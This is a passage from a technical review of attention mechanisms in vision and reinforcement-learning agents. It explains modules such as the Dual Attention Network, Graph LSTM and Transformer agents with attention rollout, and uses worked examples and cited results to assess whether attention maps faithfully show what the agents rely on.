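The mask is also hard to draw as a heatmap, because it has a separate value for every channel (the output of one filter) at every location. With 64 channels, the heatmap has to average 64 values at each location or pick one. The error rose from 5.52% to 6.33% when Wang and colleagues restricted the mask to spatial information, and to 6.24% when they restricted it to channel information. According to the survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), predicting such a full mask directly takes a lot of computation.

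No published visual reinforcement learning agent appears to use the Residual Attention Network. The closest is the agent in *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and Ballard, 2018), which uses the same arithmetic but doesn't learn its mask. The mask comes from optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moved between two frames. To avoid losing information, the researchers rescaled the mask to run from 1 to 2 before multiplying it into the features of the last convolutional layer. They compare this to the "leaky filter" theory in psychology, in which unattended messages still get through.

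They first tested the idea on a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling ball against a cluttered background, using a handmade mask that marked the true positions of the ball and paddle. With this mask and batch normalisation, which rescales features to a standard range, the agent caught the ball more than 90% of the time. With the mask alone, it caught the ball about 50% of the time, no better than without the mask, even though the mask doubled the right features. In four Atari games, the optical-flow mask and normalisation together improved results moderately, with five training runs per method.

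A heatmap of this mask shows what moved. It would look the same for trained and untrained agents given the same frames, so it is not evidence of what an agent has learned to use.

### The Dual Attention Network

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Attention Network for Scene Segmentation*, wanted to label every pixel of a photograph as road, car, person and so on. Their network uses self-attention, in which every location has its own query and collects information from all the others. Let Aⱼ be the feature vector at location j, and let B, C and D be three feature maps that the network computes from A. They serve as keys, queries and value vectors. The position module computes

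sⱼᵢ = exp(Bᵢ · Cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Bₖ · Cⱼ)

Eⱼ = α Σᵢ sⱼᵢDᵢ + Aⱼ

Here sⱼᵢ is the weight that location j gives to location i, and Eⱼ is the module's output at location j. The final term, Aⱼ, is the residual path. The number α starts at 0 and changes during training, so at first the module outputs its input unchanged.

The channel module does the same with channels in place of locations. It compares the responses of channel i across the whole image, which form one long vector Aᵢ, with those of channel j:

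xⱼᵢ = exp(Aᵢ · Aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Aₖ · Aⱼ)

Eⱼ = β Σᵢ xⱼᵢAᵢ + Aⱼ

β also starts at 0. The network passes both outputs through another convolutional layer and adds them. On a set of street scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 70.0% without attention, 75.7% with the position module, 74.3% with the channel module and 76.3% with both.

If this module were added to the 7 by 7 feature map of a standard Atari agent, the position module would produce 49 attention maps per frame, one for each location's query. A single heatmap would have to merge them or show only one. The channel module would produce 64 × 64 weights that don't correspond to locations, and Fu and colleagues say that channel attention is hard to visualise directly. A reader would also need to know α, because if training had left it close to 0, even a crisp attention map would have almost no effect on the output.

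No published visual reinforcement learning agent appears to use the Dual Attention Network, but some combine channel and spatial attention in other ways. *TERP* (2021) guides a robot over uneven ground with a network that takes elevation maps as input and weights the channels first, then the locations. The system extracts the attention mask from the network and uses it to compute a navigation cost map, so the mask affects where the robot goes.

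*BARReL* (2022) placed a small attention layer called BAM between the first two convolutional layers of an agent that plays Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. The attention maps were meant to repair the network's activity when someone tampers with the image to mislead the agent. Maps learned in ordinary play were generally unsuitable for this, and useful ones seemed to require training under attack. This is a specialized use of attention, but the result is a reason to doubt that training on reward alone will always lead a module to mark everything the agent needs.

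### The dual-attention unit for agents that follow instructions

"Dual attention" is also the name of an unrelated module for reinforcement learning agents that receive instructions in words. In *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a room with five objects in the video game Doom. The agent sees the room in first person and must either go somewhere ("Go to the red torch") or answer a question ("What color is the torch?").

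The unit extends an earlier one from *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (2017), which multiplies the channels of the feature map by numbers computed from the instruction. In the newer agent, the feature map has exactly one channel for each word in the vocabulary. The unit then works in four steps:

1. It keeps the channels of the words that occur in the text and sets the others to zero.
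2. It adds up the remaining channels at each location and applies a softmax over all locations, which gives a spatial attention map.
3. It multiplies every channel of the original feature map by this attention map.
4. It multiplies the channels by numbers computed from the whole sentence, then adds up each channel over all locations to predict an answer.

If the text is "Go to the red pillar", a red pillar might score 3 in the "red" channel and 3 in the "pillar" channel, while a red torch scores 3 only in the "red" channel. If we ignore the other words, their totals are 6 and 3, and the softmax gives the pillar about 20 times the weight of the torch. For the question "What color is the pillar?", the attention map picks out the pillar, the third step brings back its other properties, and the last step can select the colours among them.

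In most attention modules, later layers receive features weighted by the attention map. Here, the policy receives the map itself as a list of numbers, together with the time step and the type of task. (The paper's overview adds the predicted answer, which also depends on the map.) The map gives the policy the locations of the relevant things, but there is no residual path to provide a separate description of the rest of the scene.

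Chaplot and colleagues tested the agent on words that had appeared in only one of the two tasks during training, for example by giving it instructions about pillars when only its training questions had mentioned them. In the easier setting, it followed 86% of such instructions and answered 53% of such questions correctly. No other method exceeded 33% on either task. Without the spatial attention, the agent's scores fell to 20% and 16%. An agent that walked to one of the room's five objects at random would also follow 20% of the instructions.

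A further experiment gives better evidence that the policy relies on the map. The researchers trained an agent on instructions that never mentioned "red" or "pillar", then added two channels from separate object detectors for those words. The agent followed the new instructions 95–100% of the time in the easier setting and 68–93% in the harder one. The detectors determined which objects the map highlighted, and the agent went to them. This agent had learned with labels showing where objects were, so its attention was supervised. Chaplot and colleagues also trained versions of the main agent without those labels, and the channels still lined up with the right objects in the frame they show.

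### Graph LSTM

*Semantic Object Parsing with Graph LSTM* (Liang, Shen and colleagues, 2016) presents a network that divides a picture into parts such as heads, arms and legs. The network first groups the pixels into about 1,000 superpixels, which are small irregular regions of similar colour. Each superpixel becomes a node in a graph, joined by edges to the superpixels it touches, of which there are six on average.

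Every node has features fᵢ, which are the average of the features of its pixels, as well as a memory mᵢ and a state hᵢ that its neighbours can read. The network updates the nodes one after another, beginning with those it can label most confidently. When it updates node i, it computes a gate for each neighbour j:

gᵢⱼ = σ(Wfᵢ + Uhⱼ + b)

and then a new memory:

mᵢ ← (1/n) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ⊙ mⱼ + gᵢ ⊙ mᵢ + uᵢ ⊙ cᵢ

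where n is the number of neighbours and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The first term brings in the neighbours' memories. The second keeps part of the node's own memory, and the third adds new content cᵢ through a gate uᵢ.

The gates resemble attention weights because they depend on what both regions contain and set how much each neighbour contributes. However, they use a sigmoid instead of a softmax, so raising one neighbour's gate does not lower the others. If three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.5, and dividing by three gives 0.29, 0.24 and 0.17. Raising all three scores by 10 would open all three gates almost fully but leave softmax weights unchanged. Each gate is also a vector, with one number for each memory entry, and it covers only adjacent regions. Information from distant regions passes from node to node, so no single set of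 gates shows where it came from.

Liang and colleagues compared separate gates with a single shared gate. The average overlap with the true body parts was 60.16% with separate gates and 59.21% with the shared gate. This is weak evidence that separate gates help, because the shared-gate version also ignores the neighbours' memories, and about half of the improvement comes from the background. There may also be a copying error, because the shared-gate figures are identical, to the second decimal in every category, to those the paper reports for a different experiment on the order of updates.

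Graph LSTM is also a vision design with no known published use in visual reinforcement learning. *Interpretable Structure-Evolving LSTM* (2017), a follow-up that learns to merge superpixels, still uses labelled images of body parts. The most similar reinforcement learning agents share only part of the idea. *Multi-focus Attention Network for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) divides the image into a regular grid of cells and mentions superpixels as a possible improvement. *Graph Neural Networks for Relational Inductive Bias in Vision-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bases its graph on the robot's body, and the camera image enters as a single vector.

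Speed may be one reason, since Liang and colleagues' network took half a second per image, not counting the time to find the superpixels. At that rate, the 40 million steps on which Manchin and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents would take about 230 days. Modern hardware and smaller images would reduce this a lot, but updating nodes one by one is still poorly suited to training that needs so many frames. The order of updates also depends on confidence in labels that a game doesn't provide.

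### Self-attention inside an Atari agent

Manchin and colleagues added self-attention to the standard convolutional network for Atari, after the first convolutional layer, where the feature map has 20 by 20 locations. Each location collects information from all the others, as in the position module of the Dual Attention Network. They trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, an actor-critic method.

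If x is the output of the convolutional layer and y is what the attention module computes from it, the main variant passes on x + y. Another passes on x + 2y to strengthen the attention, and a "pure" one passes on only y, which removes the residual path. The other three variants do the same but have a second attention module after the second convolutional layer. The researchers trained each variant three times on each of ten games, from different random starting points. The table gives the highest average score each reached during training.

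| Game | No attention | x + y | x + 2y | y only | x + y, two modules | x + 2y, two modules | y only, two modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 3,342 | 4,217 | 3,351 | 3,119 | 2,638 | 2,682 | 2,252 |
| Tutankham | 255 | 211 | 211 | 212 | 212 | 208 | 205 |
| Freeway | 33.5 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 31.9 |
| Atlantis | 3,445,922 | 3,272,823 | 3,387,428 | 3,120,225 | 3,093,157 | 2,958,253 | 2,583,775 |
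| Krull | 9,102 | 9,136 | 9,535 | 9,171 | 8,912 | 9,191 | 6,668 |
| Demon Attack | 222,650 | 315,727 | 294,359 | 307,539 | 329,837 | 311,438 | 5,510 |
| Bowling | 66.3 | 55.2 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| Frostbite | 2,503 | 1,481 | 1,552 | 1,036 | 3,554 | 1,426 | 3,173 |
| Asterix | 10,121 | 13,556 | 11,069 | 6,461 | 13,253 | 9,815 | 3,106 |
| Breakout | 398 | 353 | 389 | 376 | 345 | 355 | 148 |

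The main variant beat the agent without attention in five games. It scored 315,727 against 222,650 in Demon Attack and was also clearly ahead in Asterix and Ms. Pacman. Its lead in Freeway and Krull was about 1% or less, which is very weak evidence of an improvement given three runs and no reported spread. It scored about 40% lower than the agent without attention in Frostbite and trailed by smaller margins in the other four games.

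Manchin and colleagues also report that attention "in one form or another" helped in 60% of the games. That figure comes from comparing the best of six variants with a single baseline, so chance alone would favour attention.

Removing the residual path usually lowered the score. With one module, the pure variant did worse than the main one in seven of the ten games, though often only slightly, and in Demon Attack it still scored far higher than the agent without attention. With two modules, the pure variant did worse than its counterpart in nine games, and in Demon Attack it scored 5,510 compared with 329,837. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with image classifiers, where the residual path mattered more as more modules were added. The effect of doubling y is harder to interpret. The variant with doubled y did better than the main one in six games and worse in four, and since the network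 can learn to make y larger or smaller, the factor of two mostly changes where training starts.

Manchin and colleagues made the paper's pictures with Grad-CAM, computing a map for the chosen action and stretching it over the frame, rather than by drawing the attention weights. They chose Grad-CAM because blurring patches of four stacked frames would have taken too much computing. It also gave them maps of the baseline agent for comparison. They describe their method as a faithful visualisation of the policy, but this claim depends on Grad-CAM, and the attention module has no special part in it. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) seem to miss this in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they describe the earlier work as "using an attention map for the policy".

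In Ms. Pacman, the baseline agent's Grad-CAM maps covered a small area around the character. The main variant's maps also covered nearby corridors and the far side of the maze, where enemies might enter. In one sequence, the map highlighted a place where an enemy was visible in earlier frames but not in the latest one. The console draws some enemies only in alternate frames, and the usual image processing failed to correct for this. Manchin and colleagues consider the highlighting the first visualisation of temporal attention in a reinforcement learning agent, and they saw it only in agents with self-attention.

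The difference may well be real, though they do not count how often it occurred, but the pictures can't establish that the attention weights caused it. The first convolutional layer combines all four frames before the attention module, so the baseline agent also has access to the enemy's earlier position. Plotting the module's attention weights for the same frames would show whether it was passing information from that spot to other locations. Setting y to zero in the trained agent and recomputing the Grad-CAM map would show whether the highlight depends on the module at all.

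### Reading a map when information can go round it

A small example shows why the residual path matters so much for interpretation. Take three locations with one feature each. The ball is at the first location, where the feature is 4, and the other two have features of 1. Suppose every location gives the ball a weight of 0.01 and each of the others 0.495, and that the value vectors are just the features themselves. The attention module then computes the same number for every location:

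y = 0.01 × 4 + 0.495 × 1 + 0.495 × 1 = 1.03

| | Ball | Second location | Third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Input, x | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Without residual path, y | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| With residual path, x + y | 5.03 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Without the residual path, the next layer loses the ball's position, and the dark spot on the heatmap correctly reflects that loss. Adding the residual path delivers the ball's value of 4 in full, still differing from its surroundings by 3, but leaves the heatmap unchanged. An agent with a residual path could therefore follow the ball perfectly while its attention map showed almost nothing there.

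With a residual connection, a feature can stay strong even where the attention mask is close to zero. Suppose the features are 4 at the ball and 1 at two other locations, and the mask is 0.01 at the ball and 0.99 elsewhere. Multiplying the features by the mask gives 0.04, 0.99 and 0.99, so the ball nearly disappears. Multiplying them by one plus the mask, as a residual connection does, gives 4.04, 1.99 and 1.99, so the ball is still the strongest feature. Transformers have this problem at every layer, because they stack many attention layers with residual connections.

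So a dark region on such a map is not evidence that the agent ignores the region. A bright region is somewhat more informative, because it shows that the module is copying information from there to other places. But this may have little effect if y is small compared with x, or if later layers don't use it. Manchin and colleagues don't report the relative sizes of x and y. Their pure variants are separately trained agents, so the scores of those variants show how well an agent can learn without the residual path, not how much an agent with one depends on it. Measuring that dependence would require removing x or y from a trained agent at particular locations and watching what it does.

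A residual connection causes this problem only if it bypasses the attention module. Pham and Cangelosi's agent computes a softmax over the locations and multiplies each location's features by its weight, without adding the unweighted features back. Its later layers have residual connections, but these carry features that the attention has already weighted. As with any soft attention, though, a location with a low weight can still contribute a lot if its features are large.

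Itaya and colleagues also used plain multiplication, with one sigmoid mask for the policy and another for the value estimate. In the best of five training runs, their agent scored about as well as the same agent without masks in most of the six games they tried (e.g. 640 against 662 in Breakout) and much better in Seaquest (6,702 against 2,728). An agent with a single layer of masks therefore seems to lose little by omitting the residual path.

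They then inverted the policy mask of trained agents, replacing M with 1 − M. In the version with only a policy mask, the average score in Breakout fell from 595.8 to 2.2, close to random play. It fell by at least 94% in four other games, and from 37.5 to −75.7 in Fishing Derby. This is good evidence that the policy depends on the pattern of the mask, but weaker evidence that the bright regions are the right ones. Inversion drops a region with a mask value of 0.9 to 0.1 and raises one at 0.1 to 0.9, so the later layers receive features unlike any in training. Setting only the dim regions to zero, as Mott and colleagues did, is a gentler test of whether those regions matter. If the features were multiplied by 1 + M instead, inversion would change the same multipliers only from 1.9 to 1.1 and from 1.1 to 1.9, so a smaller drop in score would not be surprising.

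Some attention maps have no influence on the agent. *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (2022) trains a robot's DQN, freezes it, and then trains an attention branch to predict the actions the DQN chooses. Adding the branch therefore can't make the robot perform worse, but the map also can't have contributed to any of the robot's actions. It shows which regions help the branch predict what the robot will do, and the DQN may have used other regions.

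## Transformer agents with attention over patches, objects and time

A Transformer is a neural network made mainly of stacked self-attention layers. Each layer takes in a list of vectors, called tokens, and outputs a list of the same length. Within a layer, a residual connection adds the attention output to the original tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Most layers have several attention heads, each with its own weights.

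Each head in each layer of a transformer produces its own attention weights. The agent in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has four layers of eight heads, so every token has 32 sets of weights. To see how the agent's focus changed during training, the study used Grad-CAM and a method that traces relevance from the output back to the pixels. Neither method requires choosing among the 32 sets.

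### What a token stands for

The Vision Transformer, originally an image classifier, cuts an image into equal square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into one token. An Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels gives 144 tokens with patches 7 pixels wide, and nine with patches 28 pixels wide. Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, so the network adds a vector to each token that encodes the patch's position in the image.

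Tokens can also represent earlier time steps. Transformer-XL, a variant of the transformer, caches the vectors it computed at recent steps so that new tokens can attend to them. Unlike an LSTM's state, the cache stores each step separately, so a researcher can plot the attention weights against time.

An agent can attend over both space and time. In joint space-time attention, a token attends to every location at every moment, so with 121 locations and 101 moments it has 12,221 weights per head. Divided attention takes much less computation because the token first attends to its own location at all 101 moments, then to the 121 locations in its own frame, for a total of 222 weights.

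In other agents, each token represents an object, such as a nearby car described by its position, speed and heading. Each attention weight then corresponds to a known object, so the reader doesn't have to guess which part of the image a bright cell covers. But a person or another program has to identify the objects first.

### Why one layer's weights mislead

In the first layer, a token for the ball's patch contains the ball's patch. By the second layer it also contains whatever it collected in the first. Suppose there are only two tokens, one for the paddle and one for the ball, and two layers with these weights:

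| Receiving token | Layer 1, from paddle | Layer 1, from ball | Layer 2, from paddle | Layer 2, from ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ball | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that the action depends on the paddle token after layer 2. The layer 2 map gives the ball a weight of only 0.1. But the paddle token that layer 2 reads was itself 90% ball. Multiplying the two matrices, A₂A₁, follows the information back to the input, and the ball's share of the final paddle token is

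0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

This still leaves out the residual path. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple correction called attention rollout. They average each attention matrix with the identity matrix I, in which every token keeps only its own content, and then multiply the results across all L layers:

Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â_L … Â₂Â₁

In the example, the paddle token now takes 0.45 from the ball in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 2, while the ball token keeps 0.6 of itself in layer 1. The ball's share becomes

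0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46

Each product is one route from the ball to the final paddle token, and rollout adds up the routes, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains. So the ball's share is 10%, 83% or 46%, depending on how one interprets the same weights.

The ball's share depends heavily on the assumed half-and-half split. If the residual path carried ten times as much as the attention, the share would be about 9%. Rollout also usually averages the heads, which hides any head that does something different from the rest. It omits the value vectors, the normalization steps and the small networks between attention layers. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) stress these omissions in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They use rollout to describe how attention passes information along and say that it is not a causal explanation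 of the output.

They also note that multiplying many such matrices tends to make the rows of the result alike. Each row shows where one token's content came from. In the example, the shares of the two tokens differ by 0.15 after layer 1 and by about 0.1 after layer 2. The effect grew stronger with depth in Biccari and colleagues' Transformers, which predict people's age from metabolic measurements. A deep rollout may therefore give nearly the same map for every starting token, and this similarity isn't a sign that the network has learned what matters.

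Rollout can still be much better than reading a late layer's attention directly. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer. The first layer's raw attention weights had a correlation of 0.69 with this ranking, but in later layers the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29. With rollout, it rose to 0.71 by the last layer. In a sentiment classifier, where they ranked words by gradients instead, rollout reached only 0.13 and raw attention 0.09.

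Agents with a memory usually block attention to future steps during training, so more tokens can attend to an early token than to a late one. Abnar and Zuidema warn that attention rollout will then favour early tokens unless one corrects for this.

### Six agents on four Atari games

In a master's thesis from the University of Freiburg, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) built several of these designs and compared their attention maps. George started with Mott and colleagues' bottleneck agent, using a modified version of Lovering's code. A second agent turned each frame into a single token and attended only over time, with 100 past steps in its cache. A hybrid kept the bottleneck agent's four spatial attention heads but replaced the LSTM behind them with a Transformer. George also trained a variant of the hybrid that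 learned from stored queries to save time, and two Vision Transformers, one with divided and one with joint attention.

| Agent | Pong | Enduro | Pacman | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck agent with LSTM | −20.2 | 504 | 584 | 66 |
| Attention over time only | 20.4 | 553 | 1,333 | 149 |
| Hybrid | 20.0 | 590 | 1,472 | 149 |
| Hybrid with stored queries | 19.8 | 548 | 1,007 | 142 |
| Vision Transformer, divided | 20.0 | 552 | 2,100 | 141 |
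| Vision Transformer, joint | 20.1 | 582 | 855 | 108 |

These are average scores at the end of training, which lasted 10 million steps in Pong, 30 million in Enduro and 60 million in the other two games. George used the same random seed throughout, so even the gap between 2,100 and 1,472 in Pacman could be due in large part to chance. The bottleneck agent lost nearly every point in Pong, but this version may have needed more training, so the result is weak evidence about the original design.

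The hybrid played well in all four games, but its attention maps hardly changed during play. Exceptions included one head in Pong that followed the ball in some frames and one in Breakout that sometimes covered the score, the bricks and the paddle. George also made saliency maps of the same agent using Greydanus and colleagues' blur-based method, and these did change. When the agent dug a tunnel through the wall in Breakout, the saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel's entrance, while the attention maps showed no convincing pattern.

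George concludes that the hybrid's attention didn't explain its actions well. The maps could still show the weights accurately while failing to help a person understand the agent. A head that always attends to the same cells passes on whatever those cells contain, so its map can stay the same while the information changes. The hybrid's frames also went through 15 convolutional layers before reaching the attention, enough for each cell to draw on a large part of the screen. The hybrid may therefore have needed only a few fixed cells to track the ball. Linear probes on those cells could settle this.

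The Vision Transformer with divided attention gave clearer maps. In Pong, bright patches followed the ball. In Enduro, one head highlighted both distant cars and the player's own, another followed the curve of the road, and a third attended mostly to the horizon and the area beside the track. In Breakout, one head stayed focused on the two upper corners of the wall, where the agent was trying to tunnel. George judged all of this by eye from selected frames.

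Awkwardly, the clearer maps come from the agent whose attention constrains it less. In the hybrid, everything the agent learns from a frame has to pass through the spatial weights. The other agent's Vision Transformer has residual paths, so a patch can reach the policy without any other patch attending to it. By the time this agent attends across the frame, each token also contains information from earlier frames, and the same 15 convolutional layers have blurred the patches together. The displayed map averages over 121 receiving tokens, some of which may matter very little to the action. George used a single attention layer and suggests that more layers might improve the maps, but the weights in the upper layers would then refer to tokens that the lower layers had already mixed.

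When the agent that attends only over time played Pong, the peaks in its attention moved further into the past with every step. One would expect this if the agent kept attending to a single event, such as the opponent hitting the ball, since that event is ten steps further back after ten steps. In the joint Vision Transformer, the peaks stayed at a constant distance from the present, so they fell on a different moment at every step. George suspects that this agent had merely adapted to the rhythm of the game and wasn't looking for events.

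A less damning explanation is that the agent may be comparing the present with a frame from a fixed time ago, which is a sensible way to work out how fast the ball is moving. The pattern may also come from the training set-up. In one Pong example, a head at step 373 attended mainly to steps 322, 331, 341, 351 and 363, which are about ten steps apart, and George trained this model on chunks of ten steps. Retraining with a different chunk length would show whether the spacing changes with it.

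### Named features and a maze

Checking what an agent remembers is easier if its inputs already have names. In *Attention or memory?*, Bramlage and Cortese (2020) gave their agents quantities from the Atari console's memory, such as the ball's horizontal position, instead of pixels. The input covered the last four steps, with one token for each quantity at each step. Bramlage and Cortese call these agents "neurointerpretable" because the design follows a theory from neuroscience in which attention and learning from reward shape each other.

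One experiment used up to 128 meaningless added features to test whether attention helps an agent ignore what doesn't matter. Across seven games, an agent with four heads learned slowly but held its performance better under heavy noise than agents without attention. Part of this advantage came from shuffling the order of the features, which handicaps a convolutional network because it combines neighbouring features. In Pong, the convolutional agent learned better when the relevant features were side by side.

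The attention weights paired features in ways that make sense. In Seaquest, the agent periodically combined the submarine's depth with its oxygen level. Bramlage and Cortese take this to mean that the agent is aware of the drawbacks of surfacing, but the weights show only that the two values were combined. In Breakout, attention was spread out until the ball came close to the paddle, then narrowed to the positions of both, much like the trip-wires that Mott and colleagues described.

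Their maze experiment goes further by including a test. The agent walks a figure of eight to collect rewards that appear alternately in the left and right corners. It sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it and chooses each move from its last 32 observations. All four attention heads consistently highlighted the moment when the latest reward first came into view, and two also highlighted passages through the central corridor. An obvious interpretation is that the agent remembers where the last reward was and goes to the other side.

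Bramlage and Cortese then took a trained agent and replaced every observation without a reward with a random one of the same kind. The reward memories were intact, but the agent could no longer solve the maze. When an agent took so long that the reward fell outside its 32-step memory, it turned left or right at random. The obvious reading was therefore incomplete, because the agent needed both the bright memory and at least some of the others.

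The test doesn't show which of the other memories the agent relied on, because it scrambled bright and dim memories alike. If it also scrambled the current view, the agent would have been unable to see where it was. An agent trained on scrambled observations from the start did eventually learn the task, possibly by counting the steps between rewards, so the task doesn't require the dependence seen in the first agent.

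### Attention to nearby cars

Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, trained a simulated car to turn left at a busy crossing. The agent receives a list of up to 15 vehicles, with the position, velocity and heading of each, and chooses whether to speed up, slow down or carry on. It earns 1 point for driving at full speed and loses 5 for a collision. Only the agent's car has a query. Each of two heads compares this query with the keys of all the vehicles, including the agent's, and the network adds the heads' output to the encoding of the agent's car.

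This agent earned more reward on average over 120 training runs than two others of about the same size. One read the vehicles as a fixed list and crashed often. The other read them from a grid and tended to wait until the crossing was empty, while the attention agent learned to use gaps in the traffic.

One of the two heads attended to cars from the left and the other to cars from the front and right. Weights rose as a car came closer and stayed low for cars that were far away or not on a conflicting path. In one scene, the agent had stopped for a car whose destination was unclear. As soon as that car began to turn away, its weight dropped and the agent accelerated. When no other car mattered, the weight went to the agent's own car, which makes sense because softmax weights must sum to one.

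These maps deserve more trust than most. The network encodes each vehicle separately and has only one attention layer, so information from different vehicles is not mixed before the weights apply. The residual path carries only information about the agent's own car, and the agent has no memory, so all information about other cars must pass through the attention weights. A car with almost no weight in either head can hardly affect the decision, unless its value vector is very large.

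The link between a high weight and braking is less certain. In the scene with the turning car, the car's new heading could have lowered its weight and altered its value vector, and either change might have made the agent accelerate. Leurent and Mercat interpret the maps qualitatively. Holding the weights fixed while changing the car's heading would separate the two effects.

### Robot policies

The largest Transformer policies now control robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the cups", and outputs movements. Researchers have begun to measure where these models attend instead of judging attention maps by eye. *VLA-Trace* (2026) compares attention with the true outlines of the relevant objects, which a simulator can supply. It measures what fraction of the attention falls inside the outlines, how well the tenth of the map with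 the highest attention overlaps with them, and whether the patch with the most attention is inside.

Such figures would have made George's comparison much firmer. But they measure whether the attention falls in a sensible place, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *VLA-Trace* describes this kind of attention as showing "which visual regions are used for decoding actions", but a good overlap can't establish that the agent uses those regions.

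*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to worry about these policies in particular. It cites earlier findings that attention often falls mostly on the background, and that a robot's movements may follow a similar course even when its visual input is completely masked. Such a policy could have a convincing attention map even though its movements depend little on the image. Zhang and colleagues instead blur random sets of patches, measure how far the predicted movement shifts, and attribute the shift to the blurred patches. They report that policies with more of this measured influence in irrelevant areas cope worse with unfamiliar conditions, so the scores are useful as an indicator of robustness regardless of how the map looks.

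### Attention trained by reward

In all the agents so far, reward shapes attention only indirectly, through its effect on the action. In 2026, two research groups included attention in the reward signal. Both used multimodal language models that answer questions about images and videos, and both built on a method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage.

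Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, add a term to the loss that acts on the weights. For each word the model writes, they take the last layer's attention to everything before it, averaged over the heads, and compare it with the attention p_old that the model had when it wrote the answer:

loss = A · D(p, p_old)

A is the advantage and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and ln 2 when they don't overlap. The formula doesn't specify where the model should look. Reducing the loss keeps attention near the old pattern if the answer was good, and pushes attention away from it if the answer was bad, because A is then negative.

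The method beat plain GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of the seven video benchmarks, but some of that gain only recovers accuracy lost in GRPO training. On NExT-QA, a set of questions about events in videos, the original model scored 73.7, plain GRPO 70.7 and the new method 74.1. On V*, where the questions are about small details in large pictures, the scores were 70.7, 68.6 and 73.3, a clearer improvement over the original model.

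Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, use attention more indirectly. They feed the model the correct answer and record how its attention spreads over the image. When the model then writes its own answers, words whose attention is closer to this reference get more of the credit. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 1 and three words with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The average similarity is 0.7, so the words' advantages become 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, with the total unchanged, leaving aside a weighting by position and a scaling factor. No gradient flows through the attention weights in this calculation, so training doesn't push them towards the reference.

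The average over six image benchmarks rose from 70.97 with GRPO to 73.50, though on two other models the gain was less than a point. Zheng and colleagues also ran controls, which averaged 68.92 with a reference from a wrong answer and 70.46 with the right reference but its patches shuffled, both below plain GRPO. The location of the attention evidently carried information useful for training.

Attention can carry useful information about whether a model succeeds without being the reason for its answer. Suppose a model answers a question about a dog from general knowledge while its attention happens to rest on the dog. Li and colleagues' loss would preserve that pattern just as it would if the answer had depended on it. The loss also acts on the last layer, where each token is a mixture of many others. Li and colleagues report better scores but no test of whether the attended regions produced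 the answers. This kind of training may even make attention maps harder to interpret, since a sensible-looking pattern could be there because it accompanied correct answers earlier in training.

Zheng and colleagues intervened on a model that had not yet had this training. They found the words whose attention fell most on the reference region and blocked the rest of the network from reading them. This lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than blocking other words from similar positions did. But they blocked words, not image patches, so the result shows that those words mattered but not whether the answer depended on the image region those words attended to. They treat attention as a proxy and reject reading it as a causal attribution.

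*ActGaze* (2026) alters parts of a robot's visual input, measures how much the action changes, and uses the results as labels to teach the policy where to look. A gaze map trained on these measured effects is more likely to show what the action depends on than one trained on task success. But the policy keeps changing as it learns, so the same interventions would need to be repeated after training to check the map.

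## Agents that discard part of the image

Soft attention only dims parts of the image. Other agents blank out much of it or give the policy only a few patches. Because a policy can't use what it never receives, these agents' attention maps may be easier to interpret, depending on what trained the selection and what information still reaches the policy afterwards.

Echchahed and Castro divide these methods into masks, which weight regions of the image, and patch selection, which scores pieces of the image and concentrates on the highest-scoring ones. Neither kind has to learn from reward. Some methods learn what to keep before the agent has earned any reward, and one learns it only after the agent has finished training.

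### Masks learned by rebuilding frames

In *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021) trained a mask with a self-supervised loss. Their network takes two random frames from the same game, a source and a target, and learns to rebuild the target from the source's background plus as little of the target as possible.

Let Φ(x) be the feature map that an encoder computes from frame x, and Ψ(x) the mask, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each location. The network combines the two frames as

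Φ̂(xₛ, xₜ) = (1 − Ψ(xₛ)) · (1 − Ψ(xₜ)) · Φ(xₛ) + Ψ(xₜ) · Φ(xₜ)

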